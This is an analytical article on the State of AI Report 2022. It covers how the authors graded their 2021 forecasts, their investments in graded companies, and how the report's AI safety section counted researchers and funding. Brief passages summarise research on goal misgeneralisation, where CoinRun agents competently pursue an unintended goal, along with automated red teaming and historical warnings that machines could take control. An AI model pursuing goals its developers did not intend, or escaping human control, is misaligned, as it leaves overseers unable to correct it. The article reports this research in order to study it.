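# The State of AI Report 2022: its grades for its 2021 predictions and its first AI safety section

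## The report and what its 2021 edition predicted and counted

The State of AI Report is a yearly slide deck on artificial intelligence. The London-based investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth wrote its first five editions together. They published the fifth on 11 October 2022, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it they graded their eight predictions from the year before, marking four right and four wrong. They also gave AI safety its own section for the first time (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022, *State of AI Report 2022*, web page).

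The State of AI Report 2022 grades the predictions made in its October 2021 edition. The authors review their forecasts every year, which is to their credit, but they are the only judges of whether they were right. The 2022 safety section estimates that 300 researchers work on AI safety. The launch text compares that figure with a count of fewer than 100 from the 2021 edition, although the two don't measure the same thing.

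### The authors and their investments

*Full Reference for LLMs*, Benaich's fact sheet on the report's website, dates the first edition to 29 June 2018 and the second to 28 June 2019. Since 2020, the report has come out in October. It is free to read, and its Creative Commons licence lets people reuse the material with credit. The 2021 edition, *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2021), has 188 slides on research, talent, industry and politics, and closes with predictions for the next twelve months. In 2022 the authors dropped the talent section and added one on safety.

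Benaich has a doctorate in cancer research and is the general partner of Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that backs AI and life science companies. Hogarth co-founded and ran the concert service Songkick, and by 2021 he had invested his own money in more than 100 startups. He stopped co-writing the report after 2022, and Benaich has been its sole author since.

Othmane Sebbouh, a doctoral student in machine learning in Paris, was research assistant on both the 2021 and 2022 editions. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a doctoral student in AI at Cambridge, joined for the second, and in *Welcome to State of AI Report 2022*, Benaich and Hogarth (2022) thank him for his support "particularly on AI Safety". Fourteen outside reviewers read drafts in 2021 and six did in 2022. Four people, including the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, reviewed both editions. The lists of reviewers give only names,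 so they don't show whether anyone checked the safety figures closely.

Both authors invest in the industry they write about and disclose this at the end of each deck. In 2021 Hogarth listed investments in Anthropic, ClipDrop, Faculty AI and LabGenius. *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2022) lists Anthropic and the German defence company Helsing as Hogarth's investments among the companies it covers, and refers readers to the portfolio page of Benaich's firm for his.

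Anthropic is the relevant holding here. Former OpenAI researchers led by Dario Amodei had recently founded it as an "AI safety and research company". One of the eight predictions concerns its research, it has the highest share of alignment staff in the 2021 count, and the 2022 report counted its fundraising as money for safety. The prediction raises less concern about a conflict of interest, because the authors graded it "No", which did not favour their investment. The funding count raises more, because it is a judgement call whether a company that trains large models belongs in the safety category. Benaich describes the report as independent because no AI vendor or lab sponsors it, but that description does not cover the authors' own shareholdings.

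### The eight predictions

Hogarth and Benaich gave themselves twelve months for each of these:

1. "Transformers replace recurrent networks to learn world models" is the first half, and the second is "with which RL agents surpass human performance in large and rich game environments". A transformer is a neural network that is good at finding statistical patterns in long sequences, as Kahn (2021), in *What's big in A.I. this year*, explained to readers of Fortune. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. A world model is a learned simulation: given the present state and an action, it predicts what happens next, so that a system can practise inside it. RL is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards and penalties.
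2. "ASML's market cap reaches $500B." ASML is a Dutch company that makes the machines chipmakers use, and its market cap is the total value of its shares.
3. "Anthropic publishes on the level of GPT, Dota, AlphaGo", which were OpenAI's language models, OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 and DeepMind's Go program, "to establish itself as a third pole of AGI research". AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning future machines that match and later exceed people at every economically valuable task. The first two poles were DeepMind and OpenAI.
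4. "A wave of consolidation in AI semiconductors", so mergers and takeovers among makers of AI chips, "with at least one of Graphcore, Cerebras, SambaNova, Groq, or Mythic" going to a big technology company or an established chipmaker. All five were startups.
5. "Small transformers + CNN hybrid models match current SOTA", the state of the art, "on ImageNet top-1 accuracy (CoAtNet-7, 90.88%, 2.44B params)", and they do it "with 10x fewer parameters". ImageNet is a large set of labelled photographs, and top-1 accuracy is the share of them for which a model's single best guess is correct. A CNN, or convolutional neural network, scans an image with small filters. Parameters are the numbers a network adjusts during training.
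6. "DeepMind releases a major research breakthrough in the physical sciences." DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory in London.
7. "The JAX framework grows from 1% to 5% of monthly repos created", a repo being a store of program code, "as measured by PapersWithCode". JAX is Google's software library for building machine learning models, and Papers with Code was a website that matched research papers to their code.
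8. "A new AGI-focused research company is formed with significant backing", and its plans centre on a single industry, such as developer tools or life science.

A page on the report's website, State of AI Report (2026), lists the parts of a prediction as "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". The 2021 predictions meet this standard unevenly. The forecasts about ASML, ImageNet and JAX contain numbers, so anyone with the data could grade them. The ImageNet threshold works out to 90.88% accuracy with about 244 million parameters, a tenth of CoAtNet-7's 2.44 billion. The chip forecast is nearly as easy to grade, because it depends on whether anyone buys one of the five startups, although a single purchase would barely amount to a "wave".

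For the remaining four, the grader must decide how large and rich a game has to be, what counts as "major" or "significant backing", and whether a paper is "on the level of" AlphaGo. The transformer forecast also has several conditions. Transformers have to replace the older networks in learning world models, and agents that use those models have to beat people in large and rich games. A result could meet one condition and fail the others, and the forecast doesn't specify how to grade that.

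None of the eight predictions came with a probability, so readers can only count how many came true, and a near-certainty counts as much as a long shot. When a forecaster gives probabilities, readers can check whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and can penalise a confident mistake more heavily than a tentative one.

The report's website offers two ways of counting. The strict hit rate divides full hits by all graded predictions and gives nothing for a partial success, while the other rate gives a partial success half a point. The 2021 deck's own Scorecard, the table in which the authors grade the previous year's predictions, shows the difference. Of the eight predictions from 2020, Hogarth and Benaich marked five "Yes", one "Sort of" and two "No". That makes 5 out of 8, or 62.5%, on the strict rate, and 5.5 out of 8, or 69%, with half credit. (The website now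 labels the three grades hit, partial and miss.)

The State of AI Report defends such figures by arguing that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark, because most of the forecasts concern events that rarely happen in any given year. That is fair, since a particular startup has less than an even chance of being taken over within twelve months, and a forecaster who got half of such calls right would be doing well. But the forecasts were made without probabilities, so nobody can now tell how unlikely the forecasters thought each event was.

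One of the grades for the 2020 predictions shows how much discretion the grader has even when the predicted event is clear. The prediction was that the chip company Nvidia "does not end up completing" its purchase of the British chip designer Arm. By October 2021 the deal had missed its deadline and regulators were investigating it, but it was still pending. Hogarth and Benaich graded the prediction "Yes". On the same day Kahn called them "half-right" because nobody had yet stopped the deal. Nvidia gave it up in 2022, so the prediction proved correct, but Hogarth and Benaich had marked it correct before the outcome was known.

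### The count of alignment researchers

The 2021 edition had no separate section on AI safety. Hogarth and Benaich put the material under politics, between Google's dismissal of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and slides on military drones. Benaich and Hogarth (2021) still raised the subject in the launch note, writing that research into AI safety lagged behind the commercial, civil and military use of AI. The edition's web page, State of AI Report (2021), also listed "under-resourced AI-alignment efforts" among its key themes.

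Before counting the people who work on AI safety, the report presents a forecast and a survey, each on its own slide. The forecast, by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates when somebody might be able and willing to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution. Her median year was 2052. The survey covered 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences, and 68% of them wanted AI safety to have a higher priority than it had, compared with 49% in a similar survey in 2016.

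Hogarth and Benaich counted fewer than 100 researchers working on AI alignment across seven leading AI organisations, which included both industry and academic labs. They describe alignment as the field within AI safety that studies how to give increasingly powerful systems goals that match humanity's. A note under the chart describes the method only briefly. The figures came from "primary research by State of AI team" and covered only long-term alignment work, leaving out safety research on nearer-term problems.

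The note doesn't explain how the team decided whom to count. The team might have asked the organisations or gone through staff pages and publication lists, and these methods could give quite different totals. Many people work on alignment part-time, and much of the research on making language models follow instructions could be counted as alignment or not. Others can't repeat the count without knowing the team's rule for such cases.

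The report also states in its text the share of total headcount working on long-term alignment at two of the organisations, 42% at Anthropic and 36% at "HCAI". That abbreviation could mean Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI or Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Berkeley's is more likely, because the report calls the Stanford institute "HAI" elsewhere, and a 36% share would be surprising at such a broad institute. The Berkeley centre works on alignment, and *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) includes it in a table of technical safety groups.

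If that identification is right, the shares also suggest that the team used a narrow definition. Anthropic called itself a safety company and the Berkeley centre exists to study human-compatible AI, yet by this count well over half the people at each did something else. Some of them would have been administrators and engineers, but others were presumably doing research that a broader definition would have included.

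In an April 2023 essay for the Financial Times, which also appears as Today in the Markets' *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, Hogarth put alignment at just 2% of DeepMind's headcount and about 7% of OpenAI's. He added that most of the resources went into making AI more capable. The 2021 deck lists DeepMind's alignment team as the largest. For 2% of DeepMind to outnumber 42% of Anthropic, DeepMind must have had more than 21 times as many staff. Its low share therefore reflects the company's size as much as any neglect of alignment, and the percentages do not rank the companies by effort.

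The essay also described the count differently. In the deck, the fewer than 100 people worked at seven organisations, some of them academic, but the essay described them as working "across the core AGI labs", which sounds like companies only.

In the executive summary of the same deck, Hogarth and Benaich gave a different number, writing that fewer than 50 researchers were working on AI safety full-time at the major AI labs. They did not reconcile this with the figure of fewer than 100 given 150 slides later. Both statements can be true, since each gives only an upper limit. They also describe different groups. "Major AI labs" may leave out academic centres, and "full-time" may leave out people who work on safety part-time, so the lower figure could be the industry part of the higher one.

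That is the most natural reading, but the summary refers to AI safety and the later slide to alignment, which the authors treat as one part of safety. All else being equal, the count for safety should be larger. The authors most likely used "safety" loosely in the summary and meant alignment both times.

Neither number covers the whole field. The slide after the headcount charts lists newer and smaller groups, including the Alignment Research Center, the ten-person Redwood Research, the research organisation Ought, and David Krueger's new post at Cambridge. It presents these as additions to the leading organisations, so the total probably excludes the people there, as well as anyone who worked on alignment independently. The 2021 figure is an upper limit on the number of people doing one kind of research at seven organisations, and the number working on AI safety everywhere that year would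 have been higher.

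## How the 2022 report graded its 2021 predictions

Hogarth and Benaich marked four of their eight predictions "Yes" and four "No" in the 2022 deck, and gave a line of evidence for each:

| Prediction from 2021 | Grade | Evidence the authors cited |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers replace recurrent networks in world models, and agents using them beat humans in large and rich games | Yes | DeepMind's Gato "makes progress in this direction", though without reinforcement learning; the University of Geneva's IRIS solves Atari tasks |
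| ASML is worth $500 billion | No | About $165 billion on 3 October 2022 |
| Anthropic publishes on the level of GPT, Dota and AlphaGo | No | "Not yet" |
| AI chipmakers consolidate, and a big company buys one of five named startups | No | No new deals announced |
| A small transformer and CNN hybrid matches CoAtNet-7 on ImageNet with a tenth of the parameters | Yes | Google's MaxViT, with 475 million parameters, "almost matched" it |
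| DeepMind makes a major breakthrough in the physical sciences | Yes | Three papers in mathematics and materials science |
| JAX grows from 1% to 5% of new code repositories | No | Still below 1% |
| A well-backed new AGI company focuses on one industry | Yes | Adept, which wants to reach AGI by automating software tools |

All four "No" grades are fair, but only one "Yes" grade, the one for DeepMind, is justified by the wording of the prediction.

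### Testing the four hits

The ImageNet grade is wrong, as the evidence next to it shows. The prediction was that a model would match CoAtNet-7's accuracy of 90.88% with 10 times fewer parameters. MaxViT has about 5 times fewer (475 million against 2.44 billion), and it scored 89.53%, which means it misclassified about 15% more images than CoAtNet-7 did.

"Small" is also hard to justify, since Google's *A Multi-Axis Approach for Vision Transformer and MLP Models* (2022) describes this version as the largest MaxViT. Google pre-trained it on 300 million images, far fewer than the JFT-3B collection that Dai, Liu and colleagues (2021) used to set their record in *CoAtNet*, but the prediction was about parameters, not data. By June 2022 another Google model, CoCa, had raised the record to 91%, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI newsletter June 2022* (2022).

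Neither system cited for the world-model prediction meets all of the prediction's conditions. Gato is a single transformer that can play Atari, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. The prediction was about agents trained with reinforcement learning, but Hogarth and Benaich themselves note that DeepMind did not train Gato that way, so the grade depends on IRIS.

IRIS is at least the kind of system the prediction described. In *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022) use one network to compress each frame of a game into a small number of tokens. A transformer similar to GPT takes those tokens and the agent's action, and predicts the next frame, the reward and whether the game is over. The agent learns to play entirely inside this simulation. It plays the real game only to collect data for improving the simulation, and is limited to 100,000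 actions in each game, or about two hours of play.

The results were good for so little practice, but they fall well short of the prediction. Researchers usually normalise Atari scores so that random play gets 0 and the human reference gets 1:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

IRIS beat humans in only 10 of 26 games, and its median human-normalised score was below 0.3. Its mean was 1.046, above the human level of 1, because a few lopsided wins raised it. In Boxing, IRIS scored 70.1 against the human 12.1, a normalised score of 5.8, while in Private Eye it scored 100 against 69,571. The human reference is also fairly low. According to *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024), which presents a successor to IRIS, it comes from players with about as much experience as IRIS, so they were not experts.

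Transformers had not replaced recurrent networks by then, either. Micheli and colleagues name DreamerV2, whose world model is recurrent, as the best Atari agent that learned inside a simulation, although it learned from far more data. With the same two hours of play as IRIS, a system called EfficientZero averaged 1.943 and beat humans in 14 games, helped by a search through possible future moves. It's also hard to call Pong or Breakout a "large and rich" game compared with Minecraft, which the same deck covers. The forecast was right about where research was heading, and it deserved a grade of "Sort of".

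The "Yes" for DeepMind is right, but two of the three papers don't support it because their results are in mathematics, which isn't a physical science. One describes a method in which neural networks help mathematicians find patterns. The method led to a new theorem about knots and a proposed algorithm for a 40-year-old conjecture in representation theory. The other presents AlphaTensor, which found new ways to multiply matrices.

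The paper on density functional theory does qualify. Chemists and physicists use this theory to calculate the energies of electrons, but the calculation depends on the exact functional, a mathematical object they can only approximate. DeepMind trained a neural network to approximate it, and put the known mathematical constraints into the training data instead of building them into the network.

The next slide has a better example, which Hogarth and Benaich didn't count. DeepMind used reinforcement learning to control the magnetic coils that hold hot plasma in place in an experimental fusion reactor in Lausanne. The coils need adjusting thousands of times per second, and the system managed this first in simulation and then on the real machine. In their later summary of the edition, Benaich and Hogarth highlight plasma control and leave out the density functional work. People can disagree about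 what counts as "major", but the "Yes" is reasonable given results like these in both chemistry and physics within a year.

Adept is harder to grade, but half credit seems about right. It was new and aiming for AGI. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, two of the researchers who invented the transformer, launched it with David Luan from OpenAI. Hogarth and Benaich don't state how much money it had raised. The main problem is that the prediction asked for a plan centred on a "sector vertical", meaning a single industry, and Adept wanted to automate how people and businesses in general use computers. But Hogarth and Benaich's own examples of sectors included developer tools, which programmers use in every industry, so they evidently defined the term loosely.

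Benaich's firm had also invested in Adept, as Air Street Press announced in the June 2022 newsletter. The authors don't mention the investment next to the grade. Benaich forecast that investors would back a certain kind of company, backed one himself, and then helped mark the forecast correct, though his investment doesn't make the grade wrong.

The State of AI Report website now defines a partial as a forecast that was right in direction but failed a specific condition, such as when a threshold "was approached but not crossed". The ImageNet, world-model and Adept forecasts all fit that definition. Regrading them as partials leaves one full hit out of eight, a strict hit rate of 12.5%, or 31% with half credit for partials. A generous grader could count Adept as a full hit, which raises those rates to 25% and 37.5%. Reaching the published 50% also requires giving full marks to an image model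 that missed both of its numerical targets.

The 2021 predictions are the only set in the report's history with no partial grades. Hogarth and Benaich could have used "Sort of", as they had in 2021 and did again on the slide after the scorecard.

### What became of the four misses

ASML did reach $500 billion, but more than three years late. RTÉ's *ASML tops $500 billion market cap as TSMC plans to spend more* reported that it first did so on 15 January 2026, after its biggest customer, the chipmaker TSMC, announced higher spending than investors had expected. By July it was worth about $700 billion, according to The Next Web's *Dutch company ASML is $300bn from a trillion*. The German market report *ASML-Aktie +3%* (2026) put its value at 600 billion, presumably in euros, on 14 October, when its shares were up about 69% since the start of the year.

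The Anthropic forecast also came true late, so "Not yet" was a fair grade in October 2022. The company released its first Claude model in March 2023, five months after the deadline, and by late 2026 it was one of the leading AI developers, together with OpenAI and Google.

The wave of chip mergers has been slower and smaller than Hogarth and Benaich expected. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, bought Graphcore in July 2024. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its chief executive without buying the company. The State of AI Report describes the forecast as "semiconductor consolidation that never closed", which is true of the twelve months the forecast covered but leaves out SoftBank's later purchase of Graphcore.

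The JAX forecast can no longer be tracked on its original measure, because Papers with Code closed in July 2025. JAX had not grown by that measure at the deadline, so there is little basis for calling the forecast merely early. State of AI Report says the main thing its misses have in common is "timing, more than direction", which fits the ASML and Anthropic forecasts much better than the JAX one.

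### What outside forecasters expected

In *How many State of AI Report 2021 predictions will be judged true* (2021), the forecasting website Metaculus asked its users to predict how many the authors would judge true. About 30 forecasters took part, and their final median was 3.07. The question resolved at 3, although the 2022 report shows four "Yes" grades. The reason for the difference is unknown. Metaculus resolved the question on the day the report came out, so somebody may have miscounted. The person resolving it may also have read the hedged evidence for the world-model forecast and not counted it as true, but the question was about the authors' judgement, and they had written "Yes".

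The previous year's Metaculus question, *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020), resolved as one would expect to 5, the number of "Yes" grades in the 2021 deck. The median forecast from 31 forecasters was 4.01. In both years, then, the authors judged about one more prediction true than outsiders expected. The predictions may have done well or the grading may have been lenient, but two years is too little to tell. The two medians also aren't quite comparable, since the earlier question closed at the end of 2020 and the later one stayed open until the grades were out.

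### The "better late than never" slide

Right after the scorecard, Hogarth and Benaich returned to six predictions from 2018 to 2020 under the title "better late than never". They gave five of them a "Yes" and one a "Sort of":

| Year | Prediction | New grade | Evidence the authors cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers becomes part of the US-China trade war | Yes | The US CHIPS Act limits expansion in China by companies that take its subsidies |
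| 2018 | A government in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, blocks a US or Chinese takeover of a leading machine learning company | Yes | The UK and others "blocked" Nvidia's purchase of Arm |
| 2019 | A major AI company substantially changes its governance | Yes | Anthropic set itself up as a public benefit corporation |
| 2020 | Facebook makes a major breakthrough in augmented or virtual reality with 3D computer vision | Sort of | A software tool that Facebook hadn't yet applied to either |
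| 2020 | Chinese and European defence AI startups together raise over $100 million within a year | Yes | Helsing raised $100 million in 2022 |
| 2020 | Nvidia does not complete its purchase of Arm | Yes | The companies cancelled the deal in 2022 |

The trade-war forecast was worth reconsidering, because chips had moved to the centre of the dispute by 2022. The evidence for some of the other forecasts is poor. No government blocked the Arm deal. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* correctly reports that Nvidia and Arm's owner SoftBank ended it themselves in February 2022, citing regulatory challenges. Regulators made the purchase very difficult, but the forecast was that a government would block a purchase. The same failed deal also gets a second "Yes" in the last row, for a prediction already marked "Yes" in 2021.

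The governance grade is more basically flawed because Anthropic hadn't changed its governance model. As a new company, it had chosen to be a public benefit corporation, which is a company whose legal purpose includes a public good as well as profit. The evidence wasn't new either, because Hogarth and Benaich had already reported in the 2021 deck that Anthropic was a public benefit corporation and planned a committee of outsiders with the final say on who sits on its board.

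The forecast was that the defence startups would raise the money within twelve months of October 2020, and a funding round in 2022 is outside that period. Hogarth was an investor in both Helsing and Anthropic. Including Adept, three of the "Yes" grades on these two slides depend on companies the authors had backed.

The official scorecard on the website keeps the original grades. State of AI Report has since written that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". By that rule, the slide's follow-ups are interesting but shouldn't earn the report any credit.

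### The record from 2018 to 2026

The 2026 edition graded the predictions from 2025, which brought the total to 69:

| Predictions from | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict hit rate | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
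| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| Total | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

If partly correct predictions get half credit, 2021 was the third-worst year even by the reports' own grades. Regrading that year's three doubtful hits as partials would lower the overall strict rate from 48% to 43% and the half-credit rate from 57% to 55%. One lenient year doesn't change the total much, but other years may also have been graded leniently.

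The grading also seems to have become stricter, which makes it risky to compare years. State of AI Report 2021 gave a prediction about the Arm deal a "Yes" while the deal was still pending. State of AI Report 2026 gave only a partial to a forecast that opposition to data centres would sweep the US and sway some of that year's elections. The opposition had become a major campaign issue, but the elections hadn't taken place when the report came out.

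The published hit rates for the 59 forecasts graded before the 2026 edition differ. An index page on the website gives 53%, State of AI Report gives 66% "with partial credit", and the website's accuracy page gives 59%. The 66% figure is correct only if every partial grade counts as a full hit.

The State of AI Report concedes that grading one's own forecasts takes judgement, and tells readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion". In its defence, it publishes a justification for every verdict, so anyone who finds a grade too generous can dispute it. This is a real strength, since the numbers printed beside the ImageNet grade show that it is wrong. But the website still counts that prediction as a hit, and outside readers don't necessarily check. The newsletter The Batch, in *AI's Year in Review*, repeated the DeepMind and chip grades without testing them and praised the authors for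 reviewing their own predictions. The warning about partials also doesn't quite fit the 2021 predictions, where the problems were with the full hits.

The website also promises that the authors never edit a prediction's wording after publication, but some predictions have changed. The 2023 edition predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for inference, which means running a trained model rather than training it. The website's scorecard now words this more broadly, so that building such chips also counts. Big technology companies design their own chips far more often than they buy chipmakers, so the new wording is much easier to satisfy. The 2022 scorecard also contains small, harmless edits, such as changing DeepMind "releases a major research breakthrough" to "shows a major breakthrough".

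Nobody can check the authors' other defence, that they choose unlikely events, because their forecasts have no probabilities. Forecasts with probabilities can be scored, as in an analysis of AI forecasts on Metaculus published by Open Philanthropy. Those forecasters spread their probability over a range of possible answers, and the score rewarded putting a lot of it on the answer that turned out to be right. They did better than chance on AI, since about 70% of the forecasts beat one that treated every answer in the range as equally likely. But their average score was 0.70, against 2.17 for comparable Metaculus questions on all subjects. The State of AI Report's website now lets readers vote on the predictions that are still open, which could at least give future editions an outside estimate of how likely each one was.

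## The 2022 safety section and its figure of 300 researchers

The safety section of the 2022 deck takes up twelve slides between politics and the new predictions. At the start of the deck, Hogarth and Benaich define AI safety as the study and reduction of catastrophic risks that future AI could pose to humanity. This leaves out harm from systems already in use, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs, and critics later objected to the omission. The definition also determines who the report counts as a safety researcher.

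### The argument of the slides

The section opens with three quotations. In 1951 Alan Turing expected machines to "take control" at some stage. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In 1984 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, warned that a small, careless design error could lead such machines to put their goals ahead of ours. The worry is evidently about as old as the field, though we can't tell from three quotations how many researchers shared it. Hogarth and Benaich concede that many of the concerns "still appear speculative".

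They then credit the British government with taking the lead on these risks. The government wrote in its national AI strategy of late 2021 that it took the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI seriously. The passages on the slide commit it to little more than monitoring the risk and working with researchers and security bodies to understand how to prevent a catastrophe. The authors don't compare Britain with any other country, so they give no evidence that it was ahead.

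The next slide cites a survey of the machine learning community in which 69% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, barely up from 68% in the 2021 edition. Hogarth and Benaich nevertheless present this as a sign that researchers "increasingly believe" safety is a serious concern.

The other survey on the slide was new and covered researchers in natural language processing. More than 70% thought AI would bring social change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution this century, and nearly 40% thought it could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. According to a note on the slide, the percentages include only respondents who took a side, so the shares among everyone who answered were probably lower.

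After a slide each on talent and funding, six slides summarise recent technical research. Two cover reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and further training rewards the language model for answers the second model scores highly. OpenAI used this to make GPT-3 better at following instructions, with less than 2% of the computing power of GPT-3's original training. Researchers at New York University replaced the rankings with written comments, and needed only 100 of them to bring GPT-3 up to human level on a summarising task.

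Another slide covers red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its faults. DeepMind had automated part of this by having one language model attack another. Two more slides cover interpretability, where researchers try to work out what the parts of a neural network do, and a set of 25 text adventure games that test whether an agent behaves morally.

The remaining technical slide is about goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the right skills but the wrong goal. Researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent whose goal was the coin would have earned the same rewards as one whose goal was the end of the level, and training couldn't favour either goal. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents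 still cleared the obstacles skilfully but ran to the end instead of going to the coin.

Hogarth and Benaich describe the coin game result as the first empirical demonstration of the problem. It is good evidence that a system can remain competent while pursuing a goal nobody intended, and that its developers may not notice until conditions change. It can't show how often this would happen in more capable systems, or how much damage it would do.

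Some of the other research also had commercial value. OpenAI's customers on average preferred the RLHF models to the originals, which has little to do with preventing a catastrophe. But OpenAI also planned to use RLHF as a building block for aligning AGI, so the same people could be doing product development and safety research at once. Anyone counting safety researchers has to decide whether to include them.

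### Where the 300 came from

On the talent slide, Hogarth and Benaich estimate that 300 researchers were working full-time on AI safety. As further signs of growth, they mention new organisations such as the Center for AI Safety and the more than 750 people who had taken part in an online course on AGI safety. They also note that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had begun spending half his time on safety research. In the slide's notes, they attribute the figure of 300 to a guide to AI risk from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers.

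Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the guide, estimated that about 300 people worldwide worked directly on reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of human power. About two-thirds of them, or roughly 200, did technical research. The rest worked on strategy, policy or advocacy, so some of the 300 were advocates rather than researchers.

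When a reader asked how the number could still be so low, Hilton replied that he was being strict. He didn't count people who were still training for the field, or the time he had spent writing the guide. But his data were poor. They came from AI Watch, a database that could be missing some organisations, counting people twice or including some who had left. He gave a 90% confidence interval of about 100 to 1,500 people, which Hogarth and Benaich didn't include on their slide.

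The launch text contains a worse error. Benaich and Hogarth wrote that an estimated 300 safety researchers were "now working at large AI labs, compared to under 100" in the previous edition, and they repeated this in their key takeaways. Hilton's estimate was for the whole world, and the slide doesn't mention labs. Readers of the launch text would have concluded that the big labs had at least tripled their safety staff in a year, but nobody had measured that.

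The two editions' figures differ in almost every respect:

| | 2021 edition | 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Where the people worked | Seven leading organisations, both companies and academic centres | Anywhere in the world |
| Work included | Long-term alignment research | Technical research, strategy, policy and advocacy on existential risk |
| Method | The report team's own research | 80,000 Hours' estimate from a database |
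| Result | Fewer than 100 | About 300, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,500 |

Counting researchers worldwide instead of at seven organisations would have raised the number even without any new hiring. The low end of Hilton's interval is also about the same as the 2021 limit, so the two figures are compatible with hardly any growth.

On 19 December 2022, ten weeks after the deck came out, 80,000 Hours raised its estimate from 300 researchers to 400. It said that its method had improved and that the field hadn't grown noticeably. The new figure combined three ways of counting, whose averages for technical researchers alone ranged from 196 to 580. The choice of method could therefore nearly triple the estimate of technical researchers for the same year, and roughly double the estimated total once strategy and governance are included.

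### How many worked at the labs

The most detailed evidence on where safety researchers worked is a tally by organisation from September 2022, an earlier version of the 2025 analysis of the field's growth. It lists 20 technical safety researchers at DeepMind, 20 at OpenAI and 15 at Anthropic. DeepMind and OpenAI also had about ten people each on governance and other non-technical work. Together, the three labs had 75 of the 363 people in the tally, or about a fifth. If the same share applied to the report's 300 researchers, about 60 of them worked at the large labs.

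These numbers are rough, and the confidence rating for Anthropic is low. But even the tally's upper bounds for the three companies add up to only 190. The largest group was made up of about 80 independent researchers, graduate students and participants in training programmes.

A fairer comparison with 2021 would use organisations that were probably in both counts. In the 2022 tally, the three labs and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI had about 80 technical safety researchers between them, again fewer than 100. They may well have hired safety researchers during the year, but we can't tell from the available figures. The whole field had grown by about 28% a year since 2000, according to a rough model based on the same tally. At that rate it would take more than four years to triple.

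### The "30x" comparison

Hogarth and Benaich write that safety still had "orders of magnitude fewer researchers" than AI as a whole. A chart beside this claim has the label "30x". They don't explain the calculation on the slide, but the notes contain the code and totals needed to reconstruct it.

The code runs on the web page where a conference lists its papers. It collects the line of authors under each paper, splits it into separate names, puts them all in one list and removes duplicates. For NeurIPS, the largest of three machine learning conferences in the notes, this gave 7,497 names in 2021 and 8,872 in 2022. Dividing the 2022 total by the number of safety researchers gives the figure on the chart:

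$$\frac{8{,}872}{300} \approx 29.6$$

The other two conferences, ICML and ICLR, had 4,332 and 4,115 names that year, so either would have given a ratio of about 14. A ratio of 30 is about one and a half orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so "orders of magnitude" is a slight exaggeration. The State of AI Report 2022 also describes the wider field as "growing faster than ever". The totals grew, by 18% at NeurIPS, but they cover only two years, so there is no earlier growth rate for comparison.

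A bigger problem is that the chart compares NeurIPS authors with 300 full-time safety researchers. One paper is enough to count as a NeurIPS author, so the list could include a master's student or a doctor who supplied some data. Counting only full-time researchers on both sides would make the ratio smaller.

Other problems make the ratio too small. Counting one conference in one year leaves out everyone who published elsewhere or didn't publish, including many engineers at AI companies. About 100 of the 300 worked on strategy, policy or advocacy, so few of them would have written NeurIPS papers. Counting only the 200 or so technical researchers raises the ratio to 44. Some of those researchers also publish at NeurIPS, so they are counted in both groups.

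The uncertainty in the 300 matters more than any of these. The ratio is about 6 with Hilton's upper limit of 1,500 people and about 89 with his lower limit of 100. Safety was a small part of AI research in 2022 by any of these numbers, but the chart gives no good reason to prefer a ratio of 30 to one of 10 or 60. It also doesn't show how many people were making AI more capable, since NeurIPS authors work on everything from statistical theory to medical imaging.

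Measuring both sides in the same unit would be better. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* does this by estimating the share of each company's publications that concerns safety. The companies are still hard to compare. DeepMind's share is based on an index of papers, which probably reflects fairly well how its researchers spend their time, but the shares for OpenAI and Anthropic depend on what those companies choose to post on their websites.

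### Safety money and capabilities money

The funding slide compares money for safety with money for research that makes AI systems more capable. Hogarth and Benaich found that safety funding was growing quickly, mainly because of two billionaires: Dustin Moskovitz, who gave through Open Philanthropy, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a month after the report came out. Even with venture capital included, safety funding was less than DeepMind's 2018 operating costs.

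The venture capital figures depend on how the authors classified each company. According to a footnote, they counted money raised by Adept, Hugging Face, Cohere, AI21, Stability and Inflection as capabilities funding, and money raised by Anthropic as safety funding.
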